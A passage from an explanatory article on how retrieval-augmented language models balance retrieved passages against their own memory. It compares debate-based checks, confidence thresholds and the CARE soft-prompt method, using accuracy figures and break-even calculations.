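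More elaborate checks have the same trade-off. *When to Trust Context* also sets up a debate in which one copy of the model defends the passage and another, which sees only the question, attacks it. A third copy judges whether the passage is reasonable. If it judges that it is, the system gives the passage's answer. Otherwise, the system gives the remembered answer when confidence is at least 0.9 and abstains when it is lower. With GPT-4o, accuracy on altered passages rose from 42.3% to 54.5%, and accuracy on correct ones fell from 99.3% to 94.7%. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on altered passages and fell by 7.6 points on correct ones.

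### A company manual and the open web

By Pham Van and Tran's formula for overall accuracy, a method that loses $L$ points with correct passages and gains $G$ points with false ones is worthwhile only when the share of false passages exceeds

$$\frac{L}{L + G}$$

The published scores give these break-even points:

| Method and model | Test | Loss with correct passages | Gain with false passages | Break-even share of false passages |
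|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-guided decoding, Qwen2.5-14B | Average of six datasets | 4.8 | 43.9 | 10% |
| Trained confidence reasoning, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 10.7 | 49.0 | 18% |
| Trained confidence reasoning, Llama-3-8B | FreshQA | 21.3 | 26.6 | 44% |
| Debate and confidence, GPT-4o | ClashEval | 4.7 | 12.2 | 28% |
| Debate and confidence, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | ClashEval | 7.6 | 4.9 | 61% |

The 10% in the first row is probably too low for most uses. The misleading passages in that test are mostly about facts the model knew, while the correct passages are often about facts it didn't know.

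Suppose a company has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14. Its assistant answers from the current manual, but the model learned the old period from public web pages. Staff check the manual carefully, so perhaps 1% of its passages are wrong. At that rate, truth mode would lower overall accuracy by about 4.3 points, based on the scores in the first row.

The real loss could easily be larger. Most internal rules never appeared in the model's training data, so the model could seldom correct an error in the manual from memory. The gain $G$ would then be close to zero, and no realistic error rate would justify overriding the passage. If the manual seems to contain a misprint, the assistant can give the manual's answer and say that it may be wrong. Staff can then correct the page, which they would have no reason to do if the assistant silently substituted its own answer.

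Now suppose the same company offers an assistant that searches the open web, where nobody has checked the passages and some people publish false pages on purpose. If a quarter of the passages the assistant retrieves are false, then by the same calculation, truth mode would raise accuracy by about 7.4 points.

Even on the web, the right balance depends on the question. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 57.8% of ClashEval's questions about drug doses correctly, but only 8.8% of those about news from March 2024. By the $n + m$ rule, memory is the better simple choice only if more than 42% of the passages about doses are false, or more than 91% of those about news. A web assistant should therefore rarely use its memory to overrule a report of a recent event. Comparing several independent sources would be a better check.

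### Leaving the model unchanged

A developer who retrains a model to suit the manual may make it worse at using the web. Fine-tuning on question answering can also harm unrelated abilities. *Conflict-Aware Soft Prompting for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative called CARE, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged. A second network, the context assessor, turns the passage into a soft prompt, a set of 16 vectors (lists of numbers) that the base model receives in place of the passage's words.

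The assessor is a copy of the base model with a small set of added weights, which training adjusts in two stages:

1. The assessor learns to compress two million Wikipedia passages into vectors from which the base model can reconstruct the text.
2. It then learns from Natural Questions how much the base model should rely on each passage. If the base model can't answer a question from memory, the assessor gets a passage that contains the answer. If the base model can, the assessor gets a passage on the same topic that lacks the answer.

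In the second stage, training rewards vectors that lead the frozen model to the right answer. An additional loss pulls the model's word probabilities towards a reference, which differs for helpful and misleading passages. The vectors can therefore encode both what the passage contains and how much to trust it.

CARE raised the average score over several question-answering and fact-checking tests from 43.6 to 45.8 for Mistral-7B and from 44.0 to 46.7 for Llama-3-8B. The 5.0% gain in the paper's abstract is relative and amounts to 2.2 points for Mistral. The average time per answer rose only from 1.07 to 1.19 seconds.

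Comparing CARE with the fine-tuning recipe of Yoran and colleagues shows the appeal of leaving the base model alone. On TriviaQA, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B did slightly better than CARE, at 71.9% against 69.6%. But it did worse on fact checking, which neither method had trained on (58.3% against 63.8%), and on TruthfulQA (15.2 against 27.9). Some of the TruthfulQA gap may only reflect style, because the score counts words shared with a reference answer and the recipe trains on short answers.

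Choi and colleagues also trained assessors on only one kind of passage. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy with ordinary search results, split by whether it got the question right without a passage.

| Passages in the second stage | Right without a passage | Wrong without a passage | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and misleading | 76.6% | 29.1% | 43.8% |
| Helpful only | 69.6% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
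| Misleading only | 77.6% | 7.1% | 29.0% |

Training on helpful passages alone made the model lose more of the answers it already knew. Training on misleading passages alone was far worse. It protected one more of every hundred known answers than the full mix did, but the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrected fell from 29.1% to 7.1%. Judging by these figures, the model knew about 31% of the answers without a passage, so retrieval with this assessor did slightly more harm than good.

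This is some of the clearest evidence that training only on bad passages can eliminate the benefit of good ones. It also fits the earlier prediction of when overcorrection should be strongest, because the model already knew the answer to every question in this training set. But another possible explanation is that an assessor that never has to pass an answer to the base model may stop encoding answers, leaving the base model with nothing to reject. The scores also don't show how many of the remaining errors repeated the model's closed-book answer.

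CARE has practical limits too. The main tests used one passage per question, although after further training the method also helped with three, raising accuracy on Natural Questions from 48.1% to 50.4%. Sixteen vectors may be too few for a long document. Each base model needs its own assessor, and building one requires access to the model's weights. The misleading passages in training lacked the right answer but were not written to state a false one, so resistance to planted falsehoods remains untested. The tests also had no separate measure for correct passages about facts that had changed since the base model's training.
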